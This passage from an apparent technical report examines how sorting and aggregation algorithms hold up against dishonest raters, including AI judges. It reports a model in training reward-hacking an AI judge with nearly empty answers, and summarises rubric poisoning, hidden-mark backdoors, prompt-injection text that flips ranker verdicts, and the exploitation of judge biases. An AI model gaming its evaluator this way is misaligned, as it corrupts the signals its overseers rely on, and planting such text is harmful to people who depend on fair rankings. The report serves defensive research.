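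Attackers who can only publish text may have more success if they influence a model earlier, through its pretraining data. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites research in which poisoning 0.1% of a model's pretraining data had effects that survived later training for three of four attack aims. That research did not specifically study AI judges.

Someone who can edit the judge's instructions may not need to touch its training. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes an experiment in which the attacker could edit only the rubric, the written criteria that the judge applies. The judge still did well on standard tests, but its accuracy on the attacker's chosen topics fell by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness. Models trained on its verdicts with DPO picked up the bias. Independent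 evaluators rated the altered rubrics above the originals, so human review might not have stopped the attack.

### What a mark does to a sort

A judge that always favours marked items ranks them all at the top, just as a rater who always prefers lists ranks answers with lists at the top. If 10 of 100 answers carry the mark, regardless of their quality, and the judge is otherwise accurate, the ranking contains about 450 inversions, or 9% of all pairs.

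If a marked answer becomes the first pivot, all 90 unmarked answers rank below it however good they are, so those 90 comparisons provide no information about quality. Only the other nine marked answers rank above or below the pivot on merit.

The judge's verdicts still follow a single order, with the marked answers ranked first, so they would contain no cycles even if the judge compared every pair.

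A mark's effect is proportional to how often it works. If it makes the worst of 100 answers win each comparison with probability s, that answer rises 99 × s places on average, by the same reasoning as for a human rater with a limited share of the work. At the 95% rate in the table, the answer would rise about 94 places.

### Text that misleads a sound judge

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker writes an item containing text that leads the judge to choose that item regardless of its quality. The attacker needs no access to the judge. An outsider has fewer opportunities when developers sort answers from their own models, but a model could copy planted text from a web page into its answer.

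The model in training can also exploit the judge. Al Masoud and colleagues describe research in which a model undergoing reinforcement learning came to write little besides nearly empty answers, because an AI judge gave them high rewards. Several judges marked such answers correct up to 80–90% of the time.

*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to an attack on a sorting pipeline. AI judges reordered a search engine's top 100 documents with Heapsort, picking the best of four documents at a time. The test was severe because the researchers planted prompt-injection text in every irrelevant document. They then measured the quality of the resulting top ten, on a scale where 1 is ideal. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, quality fell from 0.73 to between 0.07 and 0.30, depending on the text and its position in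 the document. The search engine's original order scored 0.51, so skipping the sort would have given better results.

Yin and colleagues also planted text in single documents that a judge had just rejected in a pairwise comparison. Llama-3.3-70B then reversed its verdict more than 99% of the time, and GPT-4.1-mini about as often. At that rate, the worst of 100 answers would rise to or very near the top of a Quicksort. Two Flan-T5 models, which have an older architecture, reversed at most 6% of their verdicts, and planted text did not make their sorted results worse. At 6%, the worst answer would rise about six places.

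Within a model family, larger models were generally easier to mislead, but other evidence on this is mixed. Al Masoud and colleagues cite tests in which attacks succeeded 50–68% of the time against open models but 27–44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Another attack succeeded 89–99% of the time against open models, and text developed on one of them also worked against GPT-4 79% of the time. These judges are all more than a year old, and current ones may be harder to mislead.

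Filters that look for planted text missed 40% to 100% of the instances of that last attack. An easier precaution is to test several wordings of the judge's instructions, since another study in the survey found that the choice of instruction template alone could change a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

### Biases that an author can learn

To exploit an honest judge's bias, an attacker only needs to know the bias and control how an answer is written. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) studies such attacks, which change an answer's style to suit the judge.

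Lukassen and colleagues tested which irrelevant features still sway current AI judges. They changed one feature at a time, such as an answer's tone, and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they repeated the same prompt. Swapping the answers' order changed at most six verdicts in 100 for the five models from 2026, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. However, the effects of emotional tone and citations had not weakened. All five current models also penalised padding in the better answer.

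Many of these reactions count against the answer that has the feature, so they would be more useful to someone who can edit a rival's answer than to the answer's own author. The effect can be large in typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Some of that drop may have been justified, because the rewriting could also have made the answers less clear.

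Most biases would move an item only past its close neighbours in a sort, because they mainly change uncertain verdicts. In most of the tests, the typed decision models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. But emotional tone and citations on the better answer reversed even confident verdicts, so they could move an item much further.

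These models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the current language models in the study, which makes them attractive for large collections. But all eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested were sensitive to the order of the answers. If the sorting software always shows the pivot first, a judge that tends to choose the first answer will rank other items below the pivot too often.

### Inconsistent judges provide cover

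If an honest judge often contradicts itself, a deliberately false verdict can look like an ordinary error. In some tests, the order in which two options are shown still seems to have a large effect on the verdict. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges from four open model families picked a different winner for 55% of pairs when the order was swapped, with rates from 42% for Qwen to 79% for Gemma. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports significant order bias in eight models that judged legal arguments.

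Some of the variation comes from how researchers read the verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, examined 924 pairs for which the judge did not begin its response with a verdict. When the researchers forced a choice from the first word, swapping the pair changed the winner 90% of the time, compared with 47.5% when they let the judge finish. A developer who reads only the first word to save money could therefore mistake a sound judge for a very biased one.

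Order also affects people's judgments. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human debate judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

Cycles are less common. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four models from 2024 and 2025 broke transitivity in 0.8% to 4.1% of cases on average, mostly on a small number of documents. *LLM-RankFusion* (Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues, 2024) had nine models compare every pair of 100 search results, which form 161,700 groups of three. GPT-4 produced about 79 cycles per query. Treating pairs whose winner changed with presentation order as ties raised the number of contradictory groups to about 4,500, or 2.8%.

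A judge can produce few cycles and still be unreliable. Gemma-7B had the fewest, less than one per query, but by far the most contradictory groups. It favoured one position so strongly that many pairs probably had no clear winner from which to form a cycle.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, looked for cycles in how three small LLMs prioritised homeless households and emergency patients. The share of groups of three that formed a cycle stayed about the same as the lists grew, but fell in their simulation of the Bradley-Terry model. They treat this as a difference between real judges and that model, but it may only reflect how they built the lists. The simulation spaced items a fixed distance apart in quality, so longer lists covered a wider range. The real lists were random samples from one dataset, so three random items are as likely to form a cycle in a short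 list as in a long one.

A developer can therefore estimate the cycle rate from a small sample. Comparing every pair of 30 items takes 435 comparisons, about two-thirds as many as sorting 100 items. But as Pokharel and colleagues point out, this check can't detect a judge that is consistently biased, so it would miss one that always favours a mark.

An inconsistent judge can also let whoever sets the starting order of the items influence the final ranking. Zeng and colleagues started Bubblesort from the reverse of each model's own ranking. With GPT-4 as the judge, the quality of the top ten fell from 0.72 to 0.40, while with Heapsort it hardly changed. Quicksort with random pivots should also be safe, since the starting order doesn't affect which items become pivots.

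### Swapping the answers

Asking the judge about each pair in both orders cancels a preference for the first or second position, but it doubles the number of questions and leaves the software without a winner when the two verdicts differ. Judges that return probabilities avoid most such ties, because the developer can average the two results. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, averaging changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points.

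A swap also helps show which honest verdicts to trust. For the four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), verdicts that survived a swap matched the reference answer 60–69% of the time, compared with 47–51% for those that did not.

But a developer who keeps only the verdicts that are the same in both orders may make manipulation worse, because planted text and hidden marks can work in either position. Yin and colleagues showed their pairs in both orders, so a success rate above 99% means that the planted text nearly always won both times. The filter would keep those verdicts and discard honest ones about close pairs.

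### Do different models make different mistakes?

A panel of different models should work best against a poisoned judge. Unless the other judges share its weights or poisoned training data, they will not react to the hidden mark that triggers it, so they can outvote it.

Planted text is harder to outvote because it can mislead several models at once. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), attacks developed on one open model worked on another 50.5% to 62.6% of the time. Al Masoud and colleagues call committees of models the strongest defence in the tests they review. In those tests, a committee of seven models with different architectures reduced the success rate to 10–19%. If the same rate held for every comparison made during a sort, the worst of 100 answers would still rise 10 to 19 places on average.

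Panels do less about honest errors, because models often make the same ones. Researchers measure this with the average correlation ρ between the errors of each pair of judges. A panel of n judges then carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated this for several panels, as did Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling:

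| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Six leading and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
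| Combinations of models and prompts (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Using judges from different companies did not prevent shared errors. The three leading models in the first row were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Copies of the same model add even less. When Hossain and colleagues trained one model twice with different random seeds, the second version added only 0.11 of an independent judge.

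The last column measures information, not how often the majority is right. On one general test, a vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of 11. On safety comparisons, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

Kohli found that the best single AI judge matched or beat the panel of nine in classifying how two sentences relate. On one dataset, the judges were wrong 9% of the time even when all nine agreed. Human annotators shared fewer errors and were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges.

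Shared biases also limit a cheaper arrangement, in which a typed decision model makes most of the judgments and a language model checks the doubtful ones. Lukassen and colleagues found that irrelevant features misled both kinds of judge on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95, so the language model would often repeat the decision model's mistake.

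## Which sorting and aggregation methods tolerate dishonest answers?

Several methods tolerate dishonest answers, but they either restrict what a rater can lie about or need many more comparisons than a single sort. One run of Quicksort never produces contradictory answers, so a sort with a lie in it looks exactly like an honest sort of items whose true order is different. No algorithm can distinguish the two without extra answers or an assumption about the lies. Most of the assumptions theorists have tried don't hold for a rater who chooses when to lie.

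### Lies about close calls

*Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* (Acharya, Falahatgar and colleagues, 2018) studies a rater who can lie as often as they like, but only about items of similar quality. The model comes from work by Ajtai, Feldman, Hassidim and Nelson. Each item has a hidden score. If two scores differ by more than one point, the answer is always correct. Otherwise, an adversary chooses it.

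No method can guarantee a perfect order under these conditions. For example, if three items have scores 0, 1 and 2, the adversary has to let 2 beat 0, but can let 0 beat 1 and 1 beat 2. Each item then has one win and one loss, so the answers don't distinguish the best item from the worst. At best, a method can guarantee that items more than two points apart end up in the right order.

If a rater can misorder only items whose scores are within one point of each other, quicksort never places an item below one that scores more than two points lower. Suppose item A scores more than two points above item B but ends up below it. The rater would have ordered the two correctly in a direct comparison, so some pivot must have beaten A and lost to B. That pivot would have to score at most one point below A and at most one point above B, which is impossible when A and B are more than two points apart.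 Comparing every pair and ranking items by their wins gives the same guarantee, so the extra comparisons gain nothing in this model.

In merge sort, small lies can combine into a large ranking error. Suppose a rater sorts eight items with scores 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, listing the best first. In the first half, they falsely prefer 3 to 4 and correctly prefer 2 to 1. When merging these two pairs, they falsely prefer 2 to 3, which gives 2, 3, 4, 1. They sort the second half correctly as 1, 0, 0, 0. In the last merge, they falsely prefer the 1 from the second half to the 2, so the final ranking is 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 0, 0, 0. An item with a score of 1 now ranks above one with a score of 4, although each lie was about two items only one point apart.

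Quicksort's weakness in this model is the number of comparisons it can require. Acharya and colleagues prove that it needs no more comparisons on average than with an honest rater if the adversary has to fix the answer to every possible question before the sort begins. An adversary who chooses answers during the sort can make it much slower. If all items have the same score, the adversary can declare each pivot the worst of its group, so each round removes only the pivot. Sorting 100 such items then takes all 4,950 possible comparisons instead of about 648. A rater paid per comparison would have a reason to do this.

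*Sorting and Selection in Rounds with Adversarial Comparisons* (Trevisan, 2023) addresses this problem with a randomized algorithm that has a slightly weaker guarantee. With high probability, items more than four points apart end up in the right order, and the number of comparisons grows no faster than n log² n. The algorithm first tries random pivots. If these don't divide the items well, many items must have similar scores, and the algorithm compares each item with a small random sample to estimate where it belongs. Ajtai and colleagues proved that without random choices, the same guarantee takes at least on the order of n^(9/8) comparisons, which exceeds n log² n for long enough lists.

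A developer who needs only the best answer, not a full ranking, needs fewer comparisons. Acharya and colleagues show that a version of Quicksort that keeps only the items that beat the pivot finds an item within two points of the best. Against an adversary who decides in advance how to answer, it takes fewer than 2n comparisons on average for n items. Comparing the current winner with each new item in turn takes only n − 1 comparisons, but small lies can then add up as they do in merge sort.

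This model does not cover the rater who prefers item 50 to item 95. Widening the threshold to 45 places would cover that lie, but the guarantee would then allow errors between items up to 90 places apart.

The model does fit the cautious rater described earlier, who lies only when the pivot is close to the target. If the rater lies only about pairs of items within ten places of each other, no item more than 20 places below item 100 can end up above it. Item 100 therefore falls at most 20 places, however often the rater lies, whereas a single unrestricted lie lowers it by 50 places on average. If a developer can deter lies about clearly different items, Quicksort limits the damage from the remaining lies.

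### A limited number of lies

Aspnes (2020), in *Notes on Randomized Algorithms*, sets students a problem in which an adversary falsifies n answers while n items are being sorted. The simple solution is to ask each question 2n + 1 times and accept the majority answer. Even if all n lies are about the same question, the other n + 1 answers are correct and form a majority. Sorting 100 items this way requires about 130,000 answers, because each of 648 questions is asked 201 times.

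The solution that needs fewer answers assumes that the adversary fixes the times of the lies in advance, such as the 12th and the 300th answer, without knowing which questions will come up then. Each round of Quicksort involves at most n comparisons. In each round, the software draws from these at random kn ln n + n times, where k is a constant, and takes the majority answer for each pair. Even if all n lies fall in one round, they are spread randomly across the pairs, so a pair gets one false answer on average and about k ln n correct ones. The false answers are very unlikely to outnumber the correct ones for any pair. The sort takes on the order of log n rounds, so it needs on the order of n log² n answers in total.

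That is a large saving for very long lists, but not for short ones. To keep the chance of any error below about 1/n, the proof sets k to 32. A single round for 100 items then takes nearly 15,000 answers, three times the number of possible pairs. A smaller k might work in practice.

A strategic rater also violates the timing assumption, because they read each question before answering it. With k = 32 and 100 items, each pair gets about 148 answers. A rater who can lie 100 times can use 75 of those lies on one pair and make the false answer the majority.

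If the rater can choose when to lie, certainty has a minimum price. Suppose they may lie up to e times, and consider two neighbours in the true ranking. If the developer has only e answers about this pair, all of them could be lies, and the opposite order would explain the data just as well. Each of the n − 1 neighbouring pairs therefore needs at least e + 1 answers, which makes

(e + 1)(n − 1)

answers in total. For 100 items, that is 198 answers to guard against one lie and 693 against six. Trevisan cites algorithms that need on the order of n log n + en comparisons, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

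Binary insertion can be protected in a similar way. Mathematicians have studied a game in which one player searches for a hidden object by asking questions and the other may lie a limited number of times. According to Trevisan, when the number of lies is fixed, the best strategies still need only on the order of log n questions to search n objects.

Protecting against a few lies may therefore be practical, but it is hard to justify any particular limit on the number of lies. A rater who answers every question can lie every time, and will probably repeat the same lie if asked the same question again. A limit is plausible only if the extra answers come from different people and the developer has reason to think few of them are dishonest.

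### Asking about every pair once

*Sorting with Recurrent Comparison Errors* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2017) assumes that repeating a question always returns the same answer, right or wrong. Its method, Window Sort, compares every pair and orders the items by number of wins. It then recounts the wins and reorders the items several times, counting only wins against opponents within a window around each item's current position, and halves the window after every count.

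Their main guarantees are for random errors, but one step in the proof holds for any errors, including deliberate lies. If raters judge every pair and at most m answers about any one item are false, ranking items by number of wins puts each one within 2m places of its true rank. This is because false answers can take at most m wins from one item and give at most m to another, so an item that belongs more than 2m places above another still has more wins.

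A single lie can then move an item by at most two places, so moving one by 50 places takes at least 25 lies. Honest mistakes also count towards m, so the guarantee weakens when raters are noisy.

The shrinking window can even cancel the effect of a false answer. If the only false answer among 100 items is that item 50 beats item 95, item 95 has 93 wins instead of 94 and ties with item 94, while item 50 gains a win and ties with item 51. Once the window covers only 25 places on each side, the false answer no longer counts, and the remaining answers restore the correct order. But judging every pair takes more than seven times as many answers as Quicksort, so the developer loses the whole saving from sorting.

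Jaiswal and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the lies concern only certain items. Any answer about one of these corrupted items may be false, and all other answers are correct. This could describe an expert who is biased about some candidates, or a rater who wants one response ranked low. If b items are corrupted, the algorithm puts all but slightly more than 3b items in the correct relative order. The number of comparisons it needs grows only a little faster than the number of items.

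With one corrupted item among 100, at least 96 items keep their relative order. This guarantee protects the other items, for example when the corrupted item becomes a pivot and false answers misplace the others. It doesn't cover where the corrupted item itself ends up, which is all that a rater with a single target cares about. If the rater favours a feature that appears in a third of the items, 3b is about as large as the list, so the guarantee protects nothing.

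### Filtering out colluding raters

In *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022) consider many voters, some of whom collude. The honest voters follow the Bradley-Terry model. The others, called Byzantine after a computing term for participants that may misbehave in any way, know the true scores, the honest votes and the algorithm.

The researchers start with Rank Centrality, a form of the spectral ranking that Ma and colleagues attacked. It works very well with honest voters, but a small constant share of liars is enough to distort it. If 73% of honest voters prefer A to B, but 10% of all voters are liars who always choose the weaker item, A gets about 66% of the votes. Collecting more votes makes this figure more precise but doesn't correct the error. If the liars' share reaches 32%, A loses its majority. In the researchers' simulations, rankings were close to random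 once about 30% of voters were voting for the weaker item.

Their method looks for suspicious voters one item at a time:

1. The same k voters compare the item with each of d opponents.
2. The software divides the opponents into two camps in every possible way. For each division, it scores voters by how much they favour the item against one camp and oppose it against the other.
3. It finds the median score and marks voters who are far from it.
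4. If it marks too many voters for any division, it discards their votes on this item.
5. Rank Centrality ranks the items from the remaining votes.

For example, if an item has a 70% chance of beating each of ten opponents, an honest voter typically gives it about four more wins than losses, plus or minus three. A liar who always votes against it gives it ten more losses than wins. Liars can avoid detection by voting much like honest voters, but then they do little damage. The software checks every division because a group might promote the item against some opponents and oppose it against others, which would make its total look normal.

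No method can work for every set of scores if at least half of the voters are Byzantine. Datar and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases with very different true scores. In the first case, the honest half votes according to the first set of scores and the Byzantine half according to the second. In the second case, the halves swap roles. Both cases produce the same votes, so no algorithm can reliably find the right scores in both. With an honest majority, the error of their method shrinks as the numbers of items and voters grow.

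But the guarantee needs a very large number of voters. If the dishonest share is (1 − ε)/2, even a faster version, which handles the opponents in batches, needs more than

36 ln(n)/ε²

voters per pair. For 100 items and a dishonest share of 20%, that is about 460. Datar and colleagues also calculate that with the thresholds from their proof, the filter would remove nobody unless there were more than 10²¹ items, so they used stricter thresholds in their experiments.

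The main simulation had 200 items and 100 votes on each of about 10,500 pairs, or about a million votes in total. Quicksort would need about 1,560 answers to sort the same items. The liars did best against the filter when they all voted according to the same random order, but the filter still roughly halved the error. None of the four strategies in the simulation targeted a single item.

The filter would be hard to use in a sort, because the developer has to decide who judges which pair before voting begins. A round of Quicksort partly meets the filter's requirements, since several raters could compare the same pivot with the same items. But the filter would score each rater on all their answers about the pivot together, and a rater who lies only about item 100 differs from an honest rater in just one of 99 answers.

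Datar and colleagues compare their work with a 2020 paper by Agarwal and three co-authors, which assumes that some pairs are completely corrupted and the rest are clean. With several voters per pair, a single liar can count as corrupting the pair. If 5% of voters are dishonest and five voters judge each pair, about 23% of pairs include a liar. The guarantee then covers a share of dishonest voters that shrinks as the list grows, at best in proportion to 1/log n, where n is the number of items. With more pairs and more computing time, one of the algorithms tolerates corruption of up to a quarter of the pairs.

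Datar and colleagues consider this division into corrupted and clean pairs unrealistic, but it suits a sort quite well because often only one rater answers each question. However, a sort doesn't collect the extra pairs that would show which answers are corrupt.

*Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries* (2026) also considers an adversary who influences which pairs raters see. The adversary can alter a uniform random sample of comparisons within limits. This is closer to raters choosing their own tasks than to raters lying.

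### Repairing a table of preferences

*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) applies robust ranking to training data for language models. The method takes a table of the probability P that each answer beats each other answer and converts each entry to log(P/(1 − P)). In the Bradley-Terry model, this equals the difference between the two answers' scores, so if the entries put A one point ahead of B and B two points ahead of C, they must put A three points ahead of C.

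A corrupted entry breaks this pattern. With 15 answers, the software can check each entry against 13 routes through a third answer. The software uses robust principal component analysis to split the table into a part that fits the pattern and a mostly zero part that contains the suspected corruption.

In one test, Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rank 15 answers to a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. They corrupted a random 10% of the 105 comparisons, and the method recovered the original table without error. When another 10% were missing, the error was about 1%. Adding 15 artificial answers, assumed to be worse than all the real ones, let the method repair a table with 40% corruption.

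They also tested deliberate corruption in data for 80 prompts. For each prompt, they added five dismissive answers, such as refusals to help, then raised these answers' scores and lowered those of the best real answers. They used DPO to train models on the original, corrupted and repaired data, and compared each model with GPT-4 Turbo in a standard test. The model trained on the original data won 8.2% of the time, the one trained on corrupted data never won, and the one trained on repaired data won 10.8% of the time. The repaired data may have done better than the original because the repair also improved entries that weren't corrupted, or the difference may come from variation between training runs.

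These results don't carry over to a single sort, because the method needs probabilities estimated from many votes per pair. After one vote, the estimate is 0 or 1, and its log-odds are infinite. Even without corruption, the method needed about 60% of the pairs, chosen at random. Quicksort compares only 46 of the 105 pairs on average, and they aren't a random sample. The formal guarantee is also much narrower than the experiments suggest. At best, it allows fewer than n/1,024 corrupted comparisons per answer, which means none in a list of up to 1,024 answers.

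Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method could treat a minority's honest preferences as corruption, and they suggest reviewing the entries it changes. The same risk applies to any filter that removes voters for being unusual.

### Several pivots and visible cycles

A developer could instead change the sort itself. In *Likert or Not*, Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025) ranked search results with AI judges using a Quicksort with several pivots. They chose it to run many comparisons at once, not to resist manipulation. This method could still limit the damage from a lie if raters compare every item with all the pivots.

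Suppose the pivots are items 25, 50 and 75, and a rater falsely says that item 95 is worse than item 50. The rater truthfully says that 95 is better than 75 and that 75 is better than 50, which contradicts the lie. If the software places items by the number of pivots they beat, item 95 ends up just below item 75. It falls 20 places, compared with 45 if item 50 were the only pivot.

Lying about item 75 instead would have the same effect without a contradiction. With three random pivots, a first-round lie can still drop the best of 100 items by 25 places on average. That is half as far as with one pivot, but the first round takes 294 comparisons instead of 99.

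This protection depends on getting a separate answer for each comparison. The judges in *Likert or Not* rank several documents in a single response, so a compromised judge could place an item below all the pivots at once.

BlitzRank, a method by Agrawal and colleagues, infers pairwise comparisons from the orderings an AI judge gives. If some answers contradict each other by forming a cycle, it treats all the items in the cycle as tied and ranks the tied groups. The researchers assume the judge has a fixed preference for every pair and interpret a cycle as a sign that the judge can't consistently separate the items.

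Treating cycles as ties works badly when a rater lies deliberately. If raters judge every pair of 100 items correctly except that they prefer item 50 to item 95, each item between those two forms a cycle with them, so all 46 items from 50 to 95 would be tied. The cycles show that something is wrong, but the ties discard much of the ranking. Counting wins in the same answers would move no item by more than two places.

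BlitzRank might not detect the contradiction, because it saves calls by asking the judge about items whose order earlier answers haven't settled. A cycle forms when a new answer contradicts a chain of earlier ones. If the judge compared only two items at a time, BlitzRank would always choose a pair with no such chain between them, so no cycle could form. Contradictions can appear only when the judge orders at least three items at once.

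### Spending the saving on protection

Sorting requires fewer comparisons because it skips those implied by earlier answers, but the skipped comparisons are the ones that could expose a lie. Robust aggregation therefore needs some of them, which reduces the saving. Judging all 4,950 pairs of 100 items eliminates the saving entirely.

The developer could run one Quicksort and put each question to seven raters, which would take 4,536 answers, slightly fewer than judging every pair once. At least four of the seven would then have to answer falsely to change a result. Longer lists allow more raters per question. With 1,000 items, the number of answers needed to judge every pair once would be enough to put each Quicksort question to 45 raters.

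## How much protection does asking several raters give?

If 5% of raters are colluding liars, asking three raters instead of one makes a false result about seven times less likely, as long as honest raters don't make mistakes. The protection is weaker when honest raters often err, and it mostly disappears when the same person or AI judge gives all the answers.

### What a majority vote is worth

Suppose 5% of raters collude, the rest always answer correctly, and the software assigns raters at random. With one rater per comparison, liars decide 5% of the results. With three, they need at least two of the votes, which happens with probability

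3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

With five raters, the chance that liars decide a comparison is 0.1%. If liars always vote against the best of 100 answers, it falls on average by 99 places times the chance that they decide a comparison. That is 5 places with one rater, 0.7 with three and 0.1 with five.

If the software never gives one person two votes on the same comparison, a lone liar can win a majority vote only when honest raters make mistakes. If honest raters are right 90% of the time, three of them reach the wrong majority only 2.8% of the time. If one of the three is a liar, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which happens 81% of the time. The majority is wrong the other 19% of the time, nearly twice as often as a single honest rater.

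For any odd number of votes n, the chance of a wrong majority is

the sum, over every j greater than n/2, of C(n, j) × e^j × (1 − e)^(n−j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n votes and e is the chance that a single vote is false. *Approximate Selection with Unreliable Comparisons in Optimal Expected Time* (2022) gives an equivalent formula for honest errors. To include liars, let c be their share of the raters and p the chance that an honest rater is right, so that e = c + (1 − c)(1 − p). The results are:

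| Votes per comparison | 5% liars, honest raters always right | No liars, honest raters right 90% of the time | 5% liars, honest raters right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

With these honest raters, a majority vote is no better than a coin toss once liars make up 44% of the pool. Beyond that point, extra votes make the result worse.

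The 90% figure is an average over easy and hard comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, one liar among three raters gets the wrong result 47% of the time when the two items are one point apart, 9% when they are three points apart and 1% when they are five points apart. A lone liar can therefore rarely change the result unless the comparison is close, and Quicksort limits the damage from lies about close comparisons. Two liars working together on a panel of three can still choose any result.

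Making every comparison in a sort come out right takes many more votes. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) derives a sufficient number for honest noise:

votes per comparison ≥ ln(N/δ) / (2(p − ½)²)

where N is the number of comparisons and δ the acceptable chance of any error. For 648 comparisons, 90% accuracy and a 5% chance of error, this gives 31 votes, although the exact formula shows that 15 are enough. If raters are right only 55% of the time, as they might be for two very similar answers, the number rises to 1,895. No developer would pay for that, and mistakes between near-equal answers do little harm anyway.

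### Where extra votes do the most good

Asking three raters instead of one about all 648 comparisons in an average sort of 100 items adds 1,296 answers. A developer with a smaller budget could use three raters only for the first split, in which raters compare the first pivot with the 99 other items. That adds 198 answers, or 31% of the original 648.

The first split is a good place to start because a false answer about a pivot causes as many inversions as there are places between the two items, as Gui and Shen proved. The first 99 comparisons are 15% of the sort, but if errors fell on comparisons at random, errors in those 99 would cause 36% of the inversions.

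The next table compares several ways to use the extra answers, again assuming that 5% of raters always vote against the best item and everyone else is always right. The last column shows how far one lie can move an item when only one rater answers the comparison.

| What three raters judge | Extra answers | Average fall of the best item | Longest move from one lie where a single rater decides |
|---|---|---|---|
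| Nothing | 0 | 5.0 places | 99 places |
| First split | 198 (31%) | 2.8 | 98 |
| Groups of more than 50 items | 457 (71%) | 1.7 | 49 |
| Groups of more than 25 items | 704 (109%) | 1.2 | 24 |
| Everything | 1,296 (200%) | 0.7 | none |

Tripling only the comparisons in the first split reduces the average fall about half as much as tripling all of them, and it adds less than a sixth as many comparisons. But a liar who waits for the second round can still lower the best item by about 25 places on average with one lie. The fall can be much larger if the first pivot is a poor item. If it is item 10, for example, 90 items remain in the upper group, and a single lie there can lower item 100 by up to 89 places.

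Assigning extra raters by group size is therefore safer than assigning them by round. If three raters judge every comparison in groups of more than 50 items, a single lie in any other group can move an item at most 49 places, whichever pivots the algorithm picks.

The developer can also collect fewer answers by asking two raters first and a third only if they disagree. The result is the same as with three votes, because two matching votes form a majority. With 5% liars and honest raters who are right 90% of the time, the first two disagree in about a quarter of comparisons. Protecting the whole sort then takes about 810 extra answers instead of 1,296.

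### Sorting the whole list again

A developer can repeat the whole sort instead of repeating questions within it. Maystre and Grossglauser's version, Multisort, runs Quicksort m times with new random pivots each time. For each pair of items, it finds which one ranks higher in most of the runs. It then orders the items by how many others they beat.

With high probability, Multisort provably puts all but a small share of items in exactly the right place, and that share shrinks toward zero as the number of items, n, grows. This guarantee requires the number of runs to grow in proportion to λ² log⁵ n, where a larger λ means that items are harder to tell apart. The proof sets aside the items that are closest in quality to a neighbour. For any pair of the remaining items, each run is slightly more likely than not to order the pair correctly, so with enough runs, most of them will give the correct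 order.

For short lists, the guarantee is only of theoretical interest. With the constant from the proof, it would require about 1.5 million sorts for 100 items and λ = 1. Maystre and Grossglauser used at most about ten in their main experiments. They also found that fitting Bradley-Terry scores to all the comparisons from the sorts gave better rankings than counting majorities, although the guarantee doesn't cover the Bradley-Terry method.

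The proof requires that each pair be ordered correctly more often than not and that the runs be independent. A dishonest rater can violate both conditions. If the same rater does every run and always votes against item 100, that item finishes last in every run and therefore in the combined ranking.

If a different rater does each of three runs, a liar needs an accomplice to get a majority. When 5% of raters are colluding liars and all other answers are correct, liars get a majority 0.7% of the time. Item 100 then falls all 99 places, so its average fall is 0.7 places. Three votes on every comparison give the same average for the same number of answers.

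Having the same rater repeat the sort helps against a false answer about one fixed pair. A rater who always chooses item 50 over item 95, but is otherwise honest, can give that false answer in only about 4% of sorts, because the software rarely presents that pair. The lie would affect at least two of three runs only about 0.6% of the time. A rater who wants to lower item 95's rank can get around this limit by voting against it whatever the pivot is.

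*Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) makes a similar distinction for honest errors. If asking again produces an independent answer, asking each question on the order of log n times, where n is the number of items, is enough to recover the exact ranking with high probability. If asking again only repeats the first answer, then even after every pair has been compared, the items' total distance from their correct positions grows in proportion to n. A single AI judge is closer to the second case, since it usually repeats its verdict.

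### Redundancy in practice

Some developers already collect several judgments per comparison. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe a Chinese dataset for which at least five AI models each judged every pair of answers in both orders. But the final preference data used only GPT-4's labels, because the researchers considered it the best model. If GPT-4 had favoured answers with a hidden mark, the other models' judgments would not have corrected the labels.

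Jin and colleagues also checked 300 pairs with three human raters. The humans agreed with each other 77% to 80% of the time, compared with 90% to 96% for the AI models. High agreement among AI judges isn't necessarily reassuring, because different models make many of the same errors.

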